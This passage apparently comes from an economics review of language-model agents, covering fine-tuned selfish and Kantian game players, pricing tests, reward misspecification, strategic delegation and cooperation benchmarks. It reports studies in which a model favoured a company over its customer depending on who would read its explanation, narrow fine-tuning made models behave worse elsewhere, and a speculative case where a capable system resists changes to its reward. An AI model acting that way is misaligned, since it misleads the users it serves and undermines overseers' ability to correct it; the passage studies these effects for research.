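The agent cooperated first in every run, although defecting is worth nearly twice as much. Beliefs carried over from its training examples would not explain this, because they also favour defecting in this game, by 23.3 to 19.8. The same calculation favours defecting in five of the six games, and the agent cooperated first in all of them.

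Lu and colleagues think this came from how they chose the training games. To distinguish a selfish player from one who hates falling behind, they included many games in which a selfish player should cooperate when moving first. In every training game, the selfish player should defect when moving second. "Cooperate first, then always defect" was therefore often the right answer, and the agent may have learned to give it by default. The reply limit probably contributed too, because the agent had learned to write a page of working before answering, and the tests left no room for any.

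The trust game is a better test of whether the agent had learned to value points, because the game wasn't in the training set. The second player faces a familiar choice between keeping the money for a payoff of $T$ and returning it for a payoff of $R$. In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 90 and 55, the selfish agent always took the 90, but in a trust game with payoffs of 90 and 50, it gave up the 90 in 82% of runs. Across all six trust games, it returned the money 55% of the time. It did so more often when keeping the money was worth more, returning it 77% of the time when $T$ was 90 and 33% when $T$ was 80.

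The trust-game prompt, as printed in the paper's appendix, contradicts itself about which of the first player's moves gives the second player a choice. This may explain the poor result, although o3-mini and o4-mini kept the money almost every time on the same task.

In the ultimatum game, the selfish agent refused every offer of 15 points and 76% of offers of 25, although refusing earned it only 10. The fitted utility function doesn't explain these refusals any better than the intended one, because its estimated envy weight is slightly negative. A positive weight could have explained them, since accepting 15 points leaves the agent 70 behind. The Kantian agent also refused 98% of the 15-point offers, although its intended function favours accepting them.

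#### A version that worked better

Lu and colleagues also report results without the identity cues they had introduced during fine-tuning. They describe the differences as small, but some are large. The selfish agent returned money in 55% of trust games with the cues and only 9% without them.

Removing the cues also made the Kantian agent's play much more exact. In the dilemma with payoffs of 90, 45, 15 and 10, two players who both cooperate get 45 each. If one exploits the other, they average 50, so a player who doesn't know which role it will have does better under a rule that leads to exploitation. With the training beliefs, the best Kantian strategy is to defect first, defect after cooperation, and cooperate after a defection. Without the cues, the agent chose this strategy in every run. With them, it cooperated 32% of the time after cooperation and 38% of the time after a defection.

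This is the best evidence in the study that training taught an agent more than a general attitude such as being nice. The behaviour carried over to the trust game, where the agent rarely returned the money when mutual trust paid only 50, no more than the average from exploitation, but always returned it when mutual trust paid 60 or 70. However, the selfish agent still cooperated first in almost every dilemma and refused the 15 points. The utility function alone also gives no reason to expect the identity cues to matter.

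### Cars and passengers

Lu and colleagues next gave the three models questions about self-driving cars from earlier studies of people. In one, the car can either swerve and kill its passenger or stay on course and kill ten pedestrians. All three models, including GPT-4o without the added training, said in every run that swerving was the moral choice.

Another study measured willingness to buy a car that always saves the most lives. The model had to imagine riding in the car with either a family member or a coworker, with 20 pedestrians in the way. The figures are average ratings from 0 to 100, and the human figures for the life-saving car are estimates read from a chart.

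| | Life-saving car, with family | Life-saving car, with coworker | Passenger-protecting car, with family |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66 | 71 | 14 |
| Selfish agent | 20 | 88 | 0 |
| Kantian agent | 66 | 67 | 7 |
| Humans | 27 | 37 | 46 |

The selfish agent rated the protective car 0 with family on board and about 1 with a coworker. The researchers interpret the low rating with family as self-interest, but the agent is a passenger in both cases, so a selfish buyer should want the car whoever sits beside it. Caring more about relatives than colleagues is a common human preference, but the function the agent learned from counts only the agent's own points.

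The Kantian agent was consistent, but this is weak evidence that the training worked, because GPT-4o without this training gave nearly the same ratings. The models also often refused to answer unless the researchers told them that the scenarios were hypothetical research. The researchers acknowledge that GPT-4o's earlier safety training may account for some of the answers.

### Prices under two prompts

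In the most economically relevant test, pairs of agents played Fish and colleagues' pricing game, where the one-period equilibrium price is about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.92. Lu and colleagues adapted the two prompts from that study, and call the prompt about long-run profit "collusive" and the prompt about exploration "competitive". Each pair played three runs of 300 rounds with each prompt, and the table gives average prices over the last 20 rounds.

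| Pair | Collusive prompt | Competitive prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Two untrained GPT-4o agents | 1.84 | 1.53 |
| Two selfish agents | 1.73 | 1.48 |
| Two Kantian agents | 1.64 | 1.44 |

Training on prisoner's dilemmas clearly affected prices in a market the agents had never seen. Under the competitive prompt, the selfish agents' average price was almost exactly the equilibrium price. This match is partly luck, because their individual prices were widely scattered around the equilibrium. The averages also come from three runs, so a few more runs could shift them noticeably.

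The prompt affected prices more than the training did. Switching prompts changed the selfish agents' average price by 0.25, more than half the gap between the equilibrium and monopoly prices. Training an agent to be selfish lowered the price by 0.11 under one prompt and 0.05 under the other. An economist who knew the selfish utility function but not the prompt could have predicted the price only to within a wide range. Chen and colleagues describe the selfish agents as settling at monopoly pricing, but the agents' prices in the February 2026 figures are well below that level.

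The Kantian agents are harder to reconcile with their function. Lu and colleagues consider their low prices consistent with a preference for outcomes that everyone could adopt. They don't calculate the price that the function implies, though the demand formula makes this possible. Suppose both firms charge $p$ and each sells to a share $s$ of customers. If one firm raises its price alone, it loses customers at a rate of $4s(1-s)$. If both raise their prices together, each loses them at the lower rate of $4s(1-2s)$, because customers can't switch to a cheaper rival. A Kantian agent with weight $\kappa$ averages the two cases, so its best price satisfies

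$$4(p-1)\big(1-(1+\kappa)s\big)=1.$$

With $\kappa=0$ the solution is the equilibrium price of 1.47, with $\kappa=0.5$ it is about 1.71, and with $\kappa=1$ it is the monopoly price. A firm that considers what would happen if its rival charged the same price should charge more than a selfish firm, because two firms charging the same price profit most at the monopoly price.

Two Kantian agents should therefore have priced well above 1.47 even in a single period, but under the competitive prompt they priced below it. They also charged less than the selfish agents under both prompts. Selfish agents can keep prices high in a repeated game, which could explain why they charged more under the collusive prompt, but it can't explain why the Kantian agents priced below 1.47. The Kantian agents may have included customers among the people their rule should suit, or associated morality with low prices.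 Neither consideration is in the utility function that generated their training examples.

Lu and colleagues also paired a Kantian agent with a selfish one. Under the collusive prompt they averaged 1.68 and 1.66. The Kantian agent tended to settle on one price, which the researchers think helped its rival keep its own price high.

### Safety tests

Chen and colleagues report that Kantian training made GPT-4o safer. Its score on a test of *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards and get harmful help, rose from 0.22 to 0.84, close to the 0.88 scored by OpenAI's o1. On questions that test whether a model relies on a stereotype even when the text supplies the right answer, accuracy rose from 0.72 to 0.97. Its factual accuracy barely changed.

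The trained model answered 96% of harmless questions that sounded dangerous, slightly more than GPT-4o did without the training, so it didn't resist jailbreaks by refusing everything.

It is much less clear that the Kantian utility function caused the improvement. The paper reports results for one trained model on these tests and doesn't give separate scores for the selfish agent. If the selfish agent improved as much, the cause might be the step-by-step reasoning that both sets of examples taught. Training a third copy of the model on 400 arithmetic problems in the same format would be an easy way to test this.

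### Training on stakeholders, risk and correct answers

Other researchers have tried to install different objectives. Foster and Rawski, in *Aligning AI Decision-Making with Organizational Values*, trained Meta's Llama 3.1, in its version with 8 billion parameters, to manage a simulated firm. The model chose between plans for wages, prices and social investment, and saw how each would affect shareholders, employees, customers and society. If $W_k$ is the benefit to group $k$ and $\theta_k$ the group's weight, the firm's utility is

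$$U=\Big(\sum_k \theta_k W_k^{\rho}\Big)^{1/\rho}.$$

The weights add up to 1, and a lower $\rho$ makes the firm care more about spreading benefits evenly. One of their sample problems offers four wages, which differ only in what shareholders and employees receive:

| Wage | Shareholders | Employees |
|---|---|---|
| $7.07 | 2,029 | 446 |
| $8.03 | 1,564 | 912 |
| $8.19 | 1,486 | 989 |
| $11.32 | −0.31 | 2,507 |

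The researchers set targets for three kinds of firm. The for-profit firm puts all its weight on shareholders, so by the formula it should pay $7.07. The second firm weights all four groups equally, with $\rho=0.75$, and should pay $8.19. The non-profit gives shareholders no weight and should pay $11.32.

Without special instructions, the model favoured employees and shareholders over customers and society. Prompts moved its choices in the intended direction, but unreliably. One prompt required it to explain why the option with the highest shareholder return was best, but it recommended "a more balanced approach" and chose an option that was better for employees and customers.

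Foster and Rawski then fine-tuned the model on 10,000 problems for each target, using *direct preference optimisation*. Each problem came with two sample answers, one choosing the best option and one choosing a random alternative, and training made the first more probable relative to the second. They report that this produced more stable preferences, closer to the targets than those produced by prompting. This is plausible, since they used 25 times as many examples as Lu and colleagues. But the sample answers show only which option is better, not by how much, so the method gives the model little information about how strongly to prefer the best option to a nearly equal alternative or a disastrous one.

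Buchanan and Foster also trained the same Llama model on strength of preference. They again used portfolios described by a return and a risk. They chose a target for the risk-aversion parameter $\beta$ and used the difference in utility between two portfolios to set the probability that the model should choose each one. Their targets were 0.0001, which is nearly risk-neutral, and 0.0045. They report that the trained model's choices matched the targets with high precision.

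The untrained model's $\beta$ was 0.009, so either target would switch its choice in the earlier example from the safe portfolio to the risky one. Of these experiments, this one gives the strongest support for the installation claim, but it is also the easiest case because the task has two numbers, a one-letter answer and no opponent. Lu and colleagues' agents also did best on the kind of decision they had trained on.

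Some gains in apparent rationality don't require a utility function. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Like an Economist*, trained a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters on economics problems that have correct answers. They first trained it on 868 worked solutions by a stronger model, then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers in the right format. Accuracy on 300 new problems rose from 48.3% to 63.0%.

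The model then played ten games against itself, 20 times each, without having trained on live play. The share of games that ended in a Nash equilibrium rose from 0.59 to 0.69. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the model had learned a general tendency towards equilibrium. However, about two-fifths of the gain came from one game, about who should wait and who should go. In the game of two competing firms, the closest of the ten to the pricing market, the share fell from 0.15 to 0.10. That is a difference of one play in 20, which is too small to show that training did any harm, but there is no sign of improvement either.

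The original model already reached the equilibrium, which is to defect, in 95% of its prisoner's dilemmas. Like o3-mini, it pursued the stated payoffs without being trained on a selfish utility function. A firm that wants an agent to maximise a payoff it can write in the prompt may therefore do better with a capable reasoning model than with a fine-tuned older one. Fine-tuning is more useful when the firm wants something harder to state in a prompt, such as a precise attitude to risk.

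### Side effects of narrow training

Training on a narrow set of choices can also change unrelated behaviour. Foster and Rawski gave their models a 100-item personality questionnaire before and after fine-tuning. The for-profit manager's answers changed significantly on 73 items, the equal-weights manager's on 24 and the non-profit manager's on 76. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about five significant changes.

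The model trained as a for-profit manager described itself as more careful and less fond of small talk, which fits a stereotype of business. The model trained as a non-profit manager gave answers that sounded greedy, although the researchers had trained it to put employees, customers and society ahead of shareholders. On a five-point scale, its agreement with the statement that it wouldn't use flattery to get a raise fell from 4.82 to 1.98, and its stated wish to live in an expensive neighbourhood rose from 1.06 to 3.73.

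Questionnaire answers, particularly those about broad traits, are weak evidence of how a model will act, and nobody has shown that the non-profit manager flatters people in practice. But these changes are too large to dismiss, and we would not have predicted them from the utility function.

There is better evidence that narrow training can change behaviour. Chen and colleagues cite experiments by Betley and others (2025), in which fine-tuning a model to write insecure code made it behave worse in many other areas. The model in Hadfield and Koh's example that advised hiring an assassin had the same kind of training. Chen and colleagues also cite a 2026 study in which rewarding good traits in one domain improved a model's results on many unrelated safety tests.

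Chen and colleagues propose that regulators test trained agents in games and simulated markets before firms deploy them. A certificate would cover one version of a model with a particular prompt, set of tools and task, and would expire if any of these changed. Such a narrow certificate is sensible, given how much the prompt affected prices and that the utility function used in training isn't enough to predict what the agent will do.

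## How an agent's utility can differ from its designer's payoffs in games

Lu and colleagues' agents departed from the functions that generated their training examples. Even if training works well enough for an agent to maximise some fixed utility function, that function can differ from the designer's payoff. This is usually unintentional and happens because the designer forgets something, rewards a substitute for what she wants, or uses a model that another company has trained or that also serves somebody else. But in a game against other players, a designer may deliberately use an agent whose goals differ from her own, because such an agent can earn her a higher payoff.

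### Instructions with gaps

As Hadfield and Koh noted, a designer can't write a complete reward, just as an employer can't write a complete contract. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, attribute the gaps in both to much the same causes. A designer can't think of every situation, careful design takes time and money, and known methods can't teach a system everything that matters. She may also leave gaps on purpose, planning to revise the reward when she knows more. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore regard misspecified rewards as routine and largely unavoidable.

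Their main example is a robot that earns a reward for each box it carries across a room. It is trained in an empty room, but after deployment someone puts a vase in its path. The reward doesn't mention vases, so a robot that maximises it will ignore the vase. A person paid per box would walk round it, because law and custom add unwritten terms to her contract, and she expects to pay for the damage, lose her job or feel ashamed if she breaks it.

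Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose building AI systems that can work out such unwritten terms. They don't think a designer could list the terms, because they depend on the setting. For example, if the boxes contain urgently needed medical equipment, the vase hardly matters, unless the patients consider it sacred.

Part of this problem looks easier now than in 2018, because a language model trained on many accounts of breakages can predict what people would say about the broken vase. But even accurate predictions of complaints may have no effect on how the model acts.

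The formal analysis here assumes that an AI system's utility is its stated reward, which is the installation claim that Turner disputes. If so, any gap between the reward and the human's values puts the system and the human in a game, since each can gain at the other's expense. More capable systems might also resist changes to their reward. If an agent expects to score 100 under its old reward, and the behaviour its designer now wants would score only 60 under that reward, it has a reason to resist unless she makes up the other 40. The first reward therefore affects how hard it is to introduce a better one. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call this part of their analysis speculative.

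### Rewards for a substitute

A designer who can't measure what she wants may reward something close to it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield borrow an example from the economists Holmström and Milgrom, in which a school pays teachers according to test scores. The teachers then spend more time on test preparation and less on creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary may work better even though scores are easy to measure. Similarly, a strong reward for speed could make a self-driving car drive inconsiderately if its developer has no reliable way to reward considerate driving.

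One remedy, which economists call selling the firm to the agent, is to reward the agent with the returns from the whole activity. The reward for a system that labels photographs on a social network would then also depend on the network's size, advertising revenue and reputation. A pricing agent's reward would be the firm's long-run profit, as economic models usually assume. This is difficult in practice because such returns arrive slowly and depend on much besides the agent's choices.

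A chatbot often can't observe the returns. *Generative AI as Economic Agents* (Immorlica, Lucier and Slivkins, 2024) models this by giving each user an AI adviser whose payoff depends on the conversation and the facts, but not on what the user then does or how it turns out.

One of their examples shows how much harm this can do even if the adviser never lies. A user must choose between a safe product, worth 0 to her, and a risky one with two features, each equally likely to be good or bad. The risky product is worth 2 if both features are good and −1 otherwise, so without advice its expected value is −0.25 and she should buy the safe one. The adviser knows both features but can tell her about only one. Its payoff is the increase in the expected value of her best choice, calculated using only the fact it tells her.

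A bad feature scores 0, because she would have bought the safe product anyway. A good one scores 0.5, because the other feature is good half the time, which makes the risky product worth $\tfrac12(2)+\tfrac12(-1)=0.5$ on average. The adviser therefore mentions a good feature whenever there is one. A user who understands this learns only that the features aren't both bad. Three equally likely cases remain, and the product is worth buying in only one of them, so its expected value is

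$$\tfrac13(2)+\tfrac23(-1)=0.$$

The advice is worth nothing to her. With the same numbers, an adviser that didn't care about her and always described the first feature would be worth 0.25, and one that shared her goals would be worth 0.5, because it would mention a bad feature whenever there was one. Immorlica and colleagues suggest that developers could avoid the problem by measuring satisfaction after users have acted on the advice.

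The prompt in *The Confidence Game* (2026) sets up another such conflict by giving an AI agent a payoff of 0.10 whenever the user delegates a task to it, while the user gains 1.00 only if the agent gets the task right. In a single round, a purely strategic agent should say whatever persuades the user to delegate.

The user makes the final decision in both settings. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) argues that having the final decision can give managers little control in a firm, because a system that selects the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority even if managers still sign off. The shopper above can choose either product but gains nothing from the advice.

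### Other people's goals

A firm that uses a general assistant also gets whatever goals the assistant's developer trained into it. GPT-4o's cooperation in games where it was instructed to earn points may be an example. Immorlica and colleagues represent such goals as a fixed penalty that the user can't remove from certain outputs.

In one example, a user wants help with an email, and the developer has penalised humour by 0.2. If she values humour at 0.75 and professionalism at 0.66, she prefers a funny email to a professional one. After the penalty, the AI system scores the funny email at only 0.55, so it writes the professional one. She can get the funny email by claiming to value humour at more than 0.8. The prompted objective then also differs from the designer's payoff, because she has exaggerated to get round the penalty.

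Exaggeration can backfire if she doesn't know what the system can write. Suppose it can also write an email that is mediocre in both respects and a better one that is fully professional and half as funny as possible, with larger penalties on both. If a user who values humour at 0.79 claims 0.71, she gets the better email, worth 1.01 to her. If she claims 0.81, she gets the mediocre one, worth 0.94. The loss is small. An economist who reads "maximise profit at all costs" in a firm's prompt shouldn't assume that the firm wants this, because it may be trying to overcome its model's caution.

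An agent may also serve two parties with conflicting interests. Phelps and Ranson (2023), in *Of Models and Tin Men*, argue that language models are normally in this situation. A company tunes a model with a small group of raters, then millions of people with different values use it, so conflict with some of them is unavoidable. Phelps and Ranson would manage the conflict as firms do with employees, through incentives and rules about who can see which information, instead of trying to give the model one correct utility function.

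In one experiment, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 acted as shopping assistants. The prompt instructed the assistant to act in the customer's best interests, but also described it as a representative of Shell who was deeply committed to the company's profits and believed in fossil fuels. The customer had $50,000 and strongly preferred an electric car. The store offered a Tesla for $40,000 and a petrol Porsche for $50,000. The assistant had to explain its choice, and the researchers varied who would see the explanation. The table shows how often the assistant bought the Porsche.

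| Model | Shell sees the explanation | Shell doesn't see it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 100% | 94% |
| GPT-3.5 | 68% | 2% |

Phelps and Ranson describe GPT-3.5's choices as roughly even when Shell could see the explanation, but the counts in their results show that it chose the Porsche about two-thirds of the time. In the other condition, 28 of GPT-3.5's 120 intended runs have no recorded choice. Even if it had chosen the Porsche in all 28, the Porsche's share would be only 25%.

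No fixed weighting of the customer's interests and Shell's explains GPT-3.5's behaviour, because each car's value to each party was the same in every condition. Its utility function would also need a term for appearing loyal to whoever was reading.

Phelps and Ranson used the paragraph about Shell as a stand-in for values that a company would normally train into a model. But both loyalties came from the prompt, so the result mainly shows how two models from 2023 resolved contradictory instructions. In a control experiment, the assistant represented OpenAI, and the customer preferred a Nazi propaganda film but would accept a romantic comedy. The assistant picked the comedy in every recorded choice. That looks more like an effect of training, although the prompt also mentioned OpenAI's ethical guidelines.

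### Choosing an agent with different goals

The differences so far have been mistakes or side effects, but in *strategic delegation* the designer wants them. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) analyses bargaining as a contest in which each side considers the expectations its actions create. Economists usually credit Schelling with the idea that a binding contract with a third party can strengthen a bargainer's position. For example, a house seller who would accept $290,000 can send an agent who loses money on any sale below $300,000. A buyer who knows this has a reason to offer more.

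John Vickers applied the idea to competing firms in 1985. *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (Fershtman and Judd, 1987) models owners who care only about profit but can pay their managers for sales as well as profit. The owners first choose their managers' incentives, then the managers see each other's incentives and compete.

Suppose two firms make the same product and choose their outputs, $q_1$ and $q_2$, at the same time. The more they produce in total, the lower the price. Each unit sells for $12-q_1-q_2$ more than it costs to make, so firm 1 earns

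$$(12-q_1-q_2)\,q_1.$$

Firm 1's best response is to produce $(12-q_2)/2$, and firm 2's is to produce $(12-q_1)/2$. If both firms maximise profit, each produces 4 units at a profit of 4 per unit, so each owner earns 16.

Now owner 1 sends an agent that treats its unit cost as 3 lower than it is. This agent maximises $(15-q_1-q_2)\,q_1$, so it produces $(15-q_2)/2$. Firm 2's agent knows this and still maximises profit, so in equilibrium firm 1 produces 6 and firm 2 produces 3. Each unit now earns a profit of 3, so owner 2 earns 9 and owner 1 earns 18, which is more than she would earn with an agent that aimed to maximise her profit.

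To see why 3 is the right amount, let the agent treat its cost as $d$ lower. Outputs are then $4+2d/3$ and $4-d/3$, and owner 1 earns

$$\left(4+\tfrac{2d}{3}\right)\left(4-\tfrac{d}{3}\right),$$

which is highest at $d=3$.

Owner 2 can also have her agent treat its cost as $d_2$ lower than it is, in which case owner 1's best discount is $3-d_2/4$. When both owners choose a discount of 2.4, each is the best response to the other. Each agent then produces 4.8 units at a profit of 2.4 per unit, so each owner earns 11.52. The table shows owner 1's profit when each owner can send either a faithful profit maximiser or an aggressive agent with a discount of 2.4.

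| | Owner 2 sends a faithful agent | Owner 2 sends an aggressive agent |
|---|---|---|
| Owner 1 sends a faithful agent | 16 | 10.24 |
| Owner 1 sends an aggressive agent | 17.92 | 11.52 |

The choice of agents is a prisoner's dilemma. Each owner earns more by sending the aggressive agent than by sending one with the owner's own payoff, whichever agent the rival sends, but both owners would earn more if neither sent the aggressive one. Customers gain when both owners send aggressive agents, because total output rises from 8 to 9.6 and the price falls.

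In Fershtman and Judd's model, owners create the discount by paying managers for a mix of profit and sales revenue. If the true unit cost is 10, a discount of 2.4 corresponds to a weight of 76% on profit and 24% on revenue.

A developer could also create a discount by mistake. If she rewards revenue instead of profit, the agent will ignore its costs. With a unit cost of 3, this mistake produces the best agent to send against a profit maximiser, and she earns 18. With a unit cost of 10, the agent produces far too much and she earns about 7. So knowing that an agent's utility differs from its designer's payoff isn't enough to tell whether the difference harms her.

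#### When firms set prices

If the firms choose prices instead of quantities, each owner wants a less aggressive agent, one that charges more than a profit maximiser would. Fershtman and Judd explain that a firm's higher price gives its rival a reason to charge more too, which helps the first firm.

In Fish and colleagues' pricing game, the demand formula implies that an owner facing a profit-maximising rival does best with an agent that treats its unit cost as about 1.24 instead of 1. Her agent charges 1.64, the rival charges 1.54, and she earns 23.7 instead of 22.3. If both owners delegate optimally, their agents treat the cost as about 1.19, both charge 1.64, and each owner earns 28.6. This time both owners gain and customers lose, without any agreement between the firms or threat of future punishment.

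Sklivas (1987), in *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives*, also found that when owners choose their managers' incentives, competition in quantities moves towards perfect competition and competition in prices moves towards collusion. The utility function a designer should want for an agent therefore depends on the kind of market the agent will enter.

The best discount also depends on the number of firms. If $n$ firms compete in quantities in the example above, each firm's best discount is $12(n-1)/(n^2+1)$. This is zero for a monopolist, which has no rival to influence, and 2.4 for two or three firms. It falls to 1.07 for ten firms and 0.12 for a hundred.

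Evidence that owners of real firms behave this way is limited. In *Executive compensation in oligopolies*, Chopin tested a model of this kind on managers' pay, and the results did not confirm its predictions.

### What strategic delegation requires

Owner 1's gain depends on firm 2 cutting its output from 4 to 3. Firm 2 will do this only if it knows what owner 1's agent maximises, owner 1 is committed to that agent, and the agent reliably maximises the function she gave it.

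#### Secret instructions

If firm 2 doesn't know about the discount, it will still produce 4. The aggressive agent will then produce 5.5, and its owner will earn 13.75, less than the 16 she would get from a faithful agent. The same happens if firm 2's agent knows about the discount but always produces 4. Whether strategic delegation works against a language model therefore also depends on how well that model responds to its opponent.

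Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, finds that a secret contract can't commit an agent if everyone knows that some contract solves the ordinary problems between owner and agent, and that the two have the same preferences over income and effort. Katz expects these conditions to fail in most cases. When they do, terms that an owner writes only to share risk or motivate the agent may also commit the agent in its dealings with others. A model's general training could have a similar effect, because a rival who can't see a firm's prompt may still know that the firm's model is cautious.

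Secret contracts may also matter more when players move in turn. *Unobservable contracts as precommitments* shows that if both players in such a game can hire agents, secret contracts can support any Nash equilibrium outcome of the original game that gives both players more than they could guarantee themselves. Some of these outcomes are better for both players, so delegation can help them cooperate. But an economist who allows for secret contracts may be unable to predict which of many outcomes will occur.

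*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review, describes work on a collective-risk dilemma in which groups succeeded significantly more often when people delegated to an agent, either by selecting a ready-made one or by programming their own. The review also cites findings that delegation can make people more selfish and lead to cheating.

#### Instructions that can change

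Suppose firm 2 has seen the aggressive agent and committed to producing 3. Owner 1 would then like to replace her agent with a faithful one, which would produce 4.5 and earn her 20.25 instead of 18. If firm 2 expects the switch, it won't cut its output to 3.

Fershtman and Judd assume that managers' contracts change rarely and that managers would learn each other's incentives through repeated play. But a firm can rewrite a model's prompt in a minute. The model's weights are harder to change, especially if another company controls them, but they determine only part of the agent's behaviour. In Lu and colleagues' pricing test, switching prompts changed prices more than training did.

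Being unable to commit can also hurt people who use AI tools that have no goals of their own. Immorlica and colleagues describe a professor who writes references for students, half of whom are strong. A strong letter takes effort, which is partly why an employer believes it. If an AI tool cuts that effort from 4 units to 1, the employer trusts strong letters less and hires after only a sixth of them, down from two-thirds. The professor's expected payoff falls from 4/3 to 1/3. She would be better off if she could commit to not using the tool, but the employer has no reason to believe her promise.

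#### Agents that don't reliably maximise

Suppose the agent's discount depends on the wording of its instructions. With one wording the agent uses its true cost, and with another it acts as if its cost were 6 lower. If the two wordings are equally likely, the average discount is still 3. A rival who can't tell which wording the agent received will produce 3, as before. The agent produces 4.5 with the first wording, which earns its owner 20.25, and 7.5 with the second, which earns her 11.25. Her average is 15.75, slightly less than a reliable profit maximiser would earn against another one.

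The same variation would cost a faithful agent's owner just as much, 2.25 on average, so noise favours faithful agents only if they are easier to make reliable. That may not be true of a capable reasoning model, since "treat your unit cost as 3 lower" is as easy to state in a prompt as "maximise profit".

Sensitivity to wording probably does more damage by making the agent hard for rivals to predict. If the designer publishes the prompt, rivals know what the designer asked for, but they still have to predict how the model will respond. Unlike the rivals of a human manager, they can test this by running the same model with the same prompt, though small differences between the test and the real market could make the results misleading.

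Fershtman and Judd explain that owners use such incentives because they leave output decisions to managers, who observe demand and costs that the owners don't. If the owners knew the market perfectly, each could order her manager to produce exactly 4, and the rival could gain nothing by distorting its own manager's goals. But uncertainty about costs also makes large distortions less attractive, so the best incentives move closer to plain profit maximisation.

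### Competition between misaligned advisers

Competition between designers can also benefit the people who use their agents, just as customers benefit when aggressive agents raise output. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) proves such a result for AI advice. Each provider in its model wants to influence what the user does, for example because it sells one of the products she might choose. In Immorlica and colleagues' model, by contrast, the adviser has no stake in her decision.

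The user's utility, $u(a,y)$, depends on her action $a$ and on a fact $y$ that she doesn't know. Provider $i$ has a utility function $U_i(a,y)$ over the same things. The central assumption is that some weighted average of the providers' functions, plus a constant $c$, comes close to the user's:

$$\Big|\sum_i w_i U_i(a,y)+c-u(a,y)\Big|\le\varepsilon\quad\text{for every } a \text{ and } y.$$

The weights are not negative and add up to 1. No single provider has to share the user's goals.

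Collina and colleagues illustrate this with a doctor whose AI advisers come from drug companies. Suppose one company makes drug A, which is right for 60% of patients, and another makes drug B, which is right for the rest. The doctor gains 1 for each correct prescription. Each company also gains 1 for each correct prescription, but it gains another 0.6 whenever the doctor prescribes its own drug and loses 0.6 whenever she prescribes the other. These biases cancel, so the average of the two companies' utilities equals the doctor's.

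If company A is the only adviser, it does best by always recommending its own drug. That earns it 1.2 per patient, compared with 1.12 for honest advice, and the doctor is right only 60% of the time. If company B also advises the doctor but reveals nothing useful, she keeps prescribing drug A and company B earns 0. If company B tells her which drug each patient needs, it earns 0.88. It could earn slightly more by slanting its advice towards its own drug, but then company A would gain by telling the truth.

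The general proof follows the same reasoning. If the doctor did worse in equilibrium than with honest advice, the providers' weighted average utility would also be lower. At least one provider would then gain by switching to honest advice, so the situation couldn't be an equilibrium. When the biases cancel only approximately, the user loses at most $2\varepsilon$ compared with having a perfectly aligned adviser. If utilities run from 0 to 1 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.05, her loss is at most 0.1.

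This version of the theorem requires that one honest adviser could tell the user enough for her to find her best action. Collina and colleagues drop that requirement in another version, where the user tests all the advisers and then uses only the best one. In both versions, each provider commits to a rule for how its model converses, and the user knows these rules and responds optimally. Collina and colleagues compare this commitment to releasing a model with fixed weights.

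The deployed model doesn't have to maximise anything. The rule it follows in conversation can include noise and odd reactions to wording, as long as the provider chose that rule to serve its own interests. The theorem therefore doesn't rely on the claim that a utility function has been installed in the model, but it does assume that providers maximise utility and can predict what their models will say.

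Collina and colleagues tested whether a weighted average of AI utilities can match a person's utility more closely than any single AI's does. They used one prompt to represent a person's moral views and up to 100 rewordings of it to represent imperfectly aligned AI systems. A language model then judged 1,000 ethical scenarios under each prompt. The best weighted average matched the original much better than any single rewording did. The results were similar for film ratings and for people's answers to opinion surveys.

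A weighted average can put all its weight on one model, so on the same data the best average always fits at least as well as the best single model. Only the size of the improvement is informative. Rewordings also suit averaging because their errors are likely to differ and partly cancel, whereas Hadfield and Koh's shopping agents share a bias. If all developers rewarded perceived helpfulness, every adviser might prefer to mention good features, and no weighting of the advisers would remove that preference.

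The theorem also applies to a single round of competition, in which a provider can switch to honest advice without consequences. Companies that compete for years could make honesty unprofitable by retaliating against a rival that tries it, just as sellers can keep prices high by punishing anyone who undercuts them.

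## How language models play against others in games and markets

Strategic delegation works only if rivals can predict how an agent will play. The simplest prediction is that a language model will maximise the payoff stated in its prompt, given its predictions of the other players' moves. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers on 826,990 decisions in 38 standard games.

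Ten of the games concern cooperation, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma. The rest cover coordination, trust, fairness, bargaining, auctions, risk and multi-step reasoning. Most lasted ten rounds. Each prompt gave the rules, the payoffs, the number of rounds and the history so far, then asked for a move. The options had neutral labels such as J and F, and both the labels and their order varied at random so that a tendency to pick the first option would not be mistaken for cooperation. This format comes from *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023) by Elif Akata and colleagues, which Affonso cites as evidence that structured prompts change how often models cooperate.

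The models differed most in how often they cooperated, from 1.5% of the time for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. People cooperate about 37% of the time in one-round prisoner's dilemmas. The models' success rates at coordinating ranged from 62% to 85%. They behaved much alike in competitive games, scoring between 0.28 and 0.38 on an index of competitiveness.

Affonso calls this a 48-fold divergence. The ratio is so large mainly because GPT-5 Nano almost never cooperates. If it cooperated 3% of the time, the ratio would halve. The gap of 70 percentage points is a better measure, and it is still very large.

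Similar scores in the other games don't show that the models maximise their payoffs. In one game, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. The equilibrium is for everyone to pick 0, but a model that picks 0 against people will probably lose, because people's first guesses average about 37, which makes the best guess about 25.

### Cooperation depends on the opponent and the model version

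Part of the gap in cooperation comes from differences in the opponents the models faced. Sixteen models, most of them cheaper, played each other, copies of themselves and fixed programs, five times in each pairing. The other nine, including Claude Opus 4.6, played only the fixed programs, once in each condition. The table shows how often some of the models cooperated, in percent.

| Model | Overall | After the opponent cooperated | After the opponent defected |
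|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2 | 77.5 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.4 | 64.8 | 4.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39.8 | 68.5 | 5.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.9 | 14.3 | 22.2 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5 | 2.1 | 1.0 |

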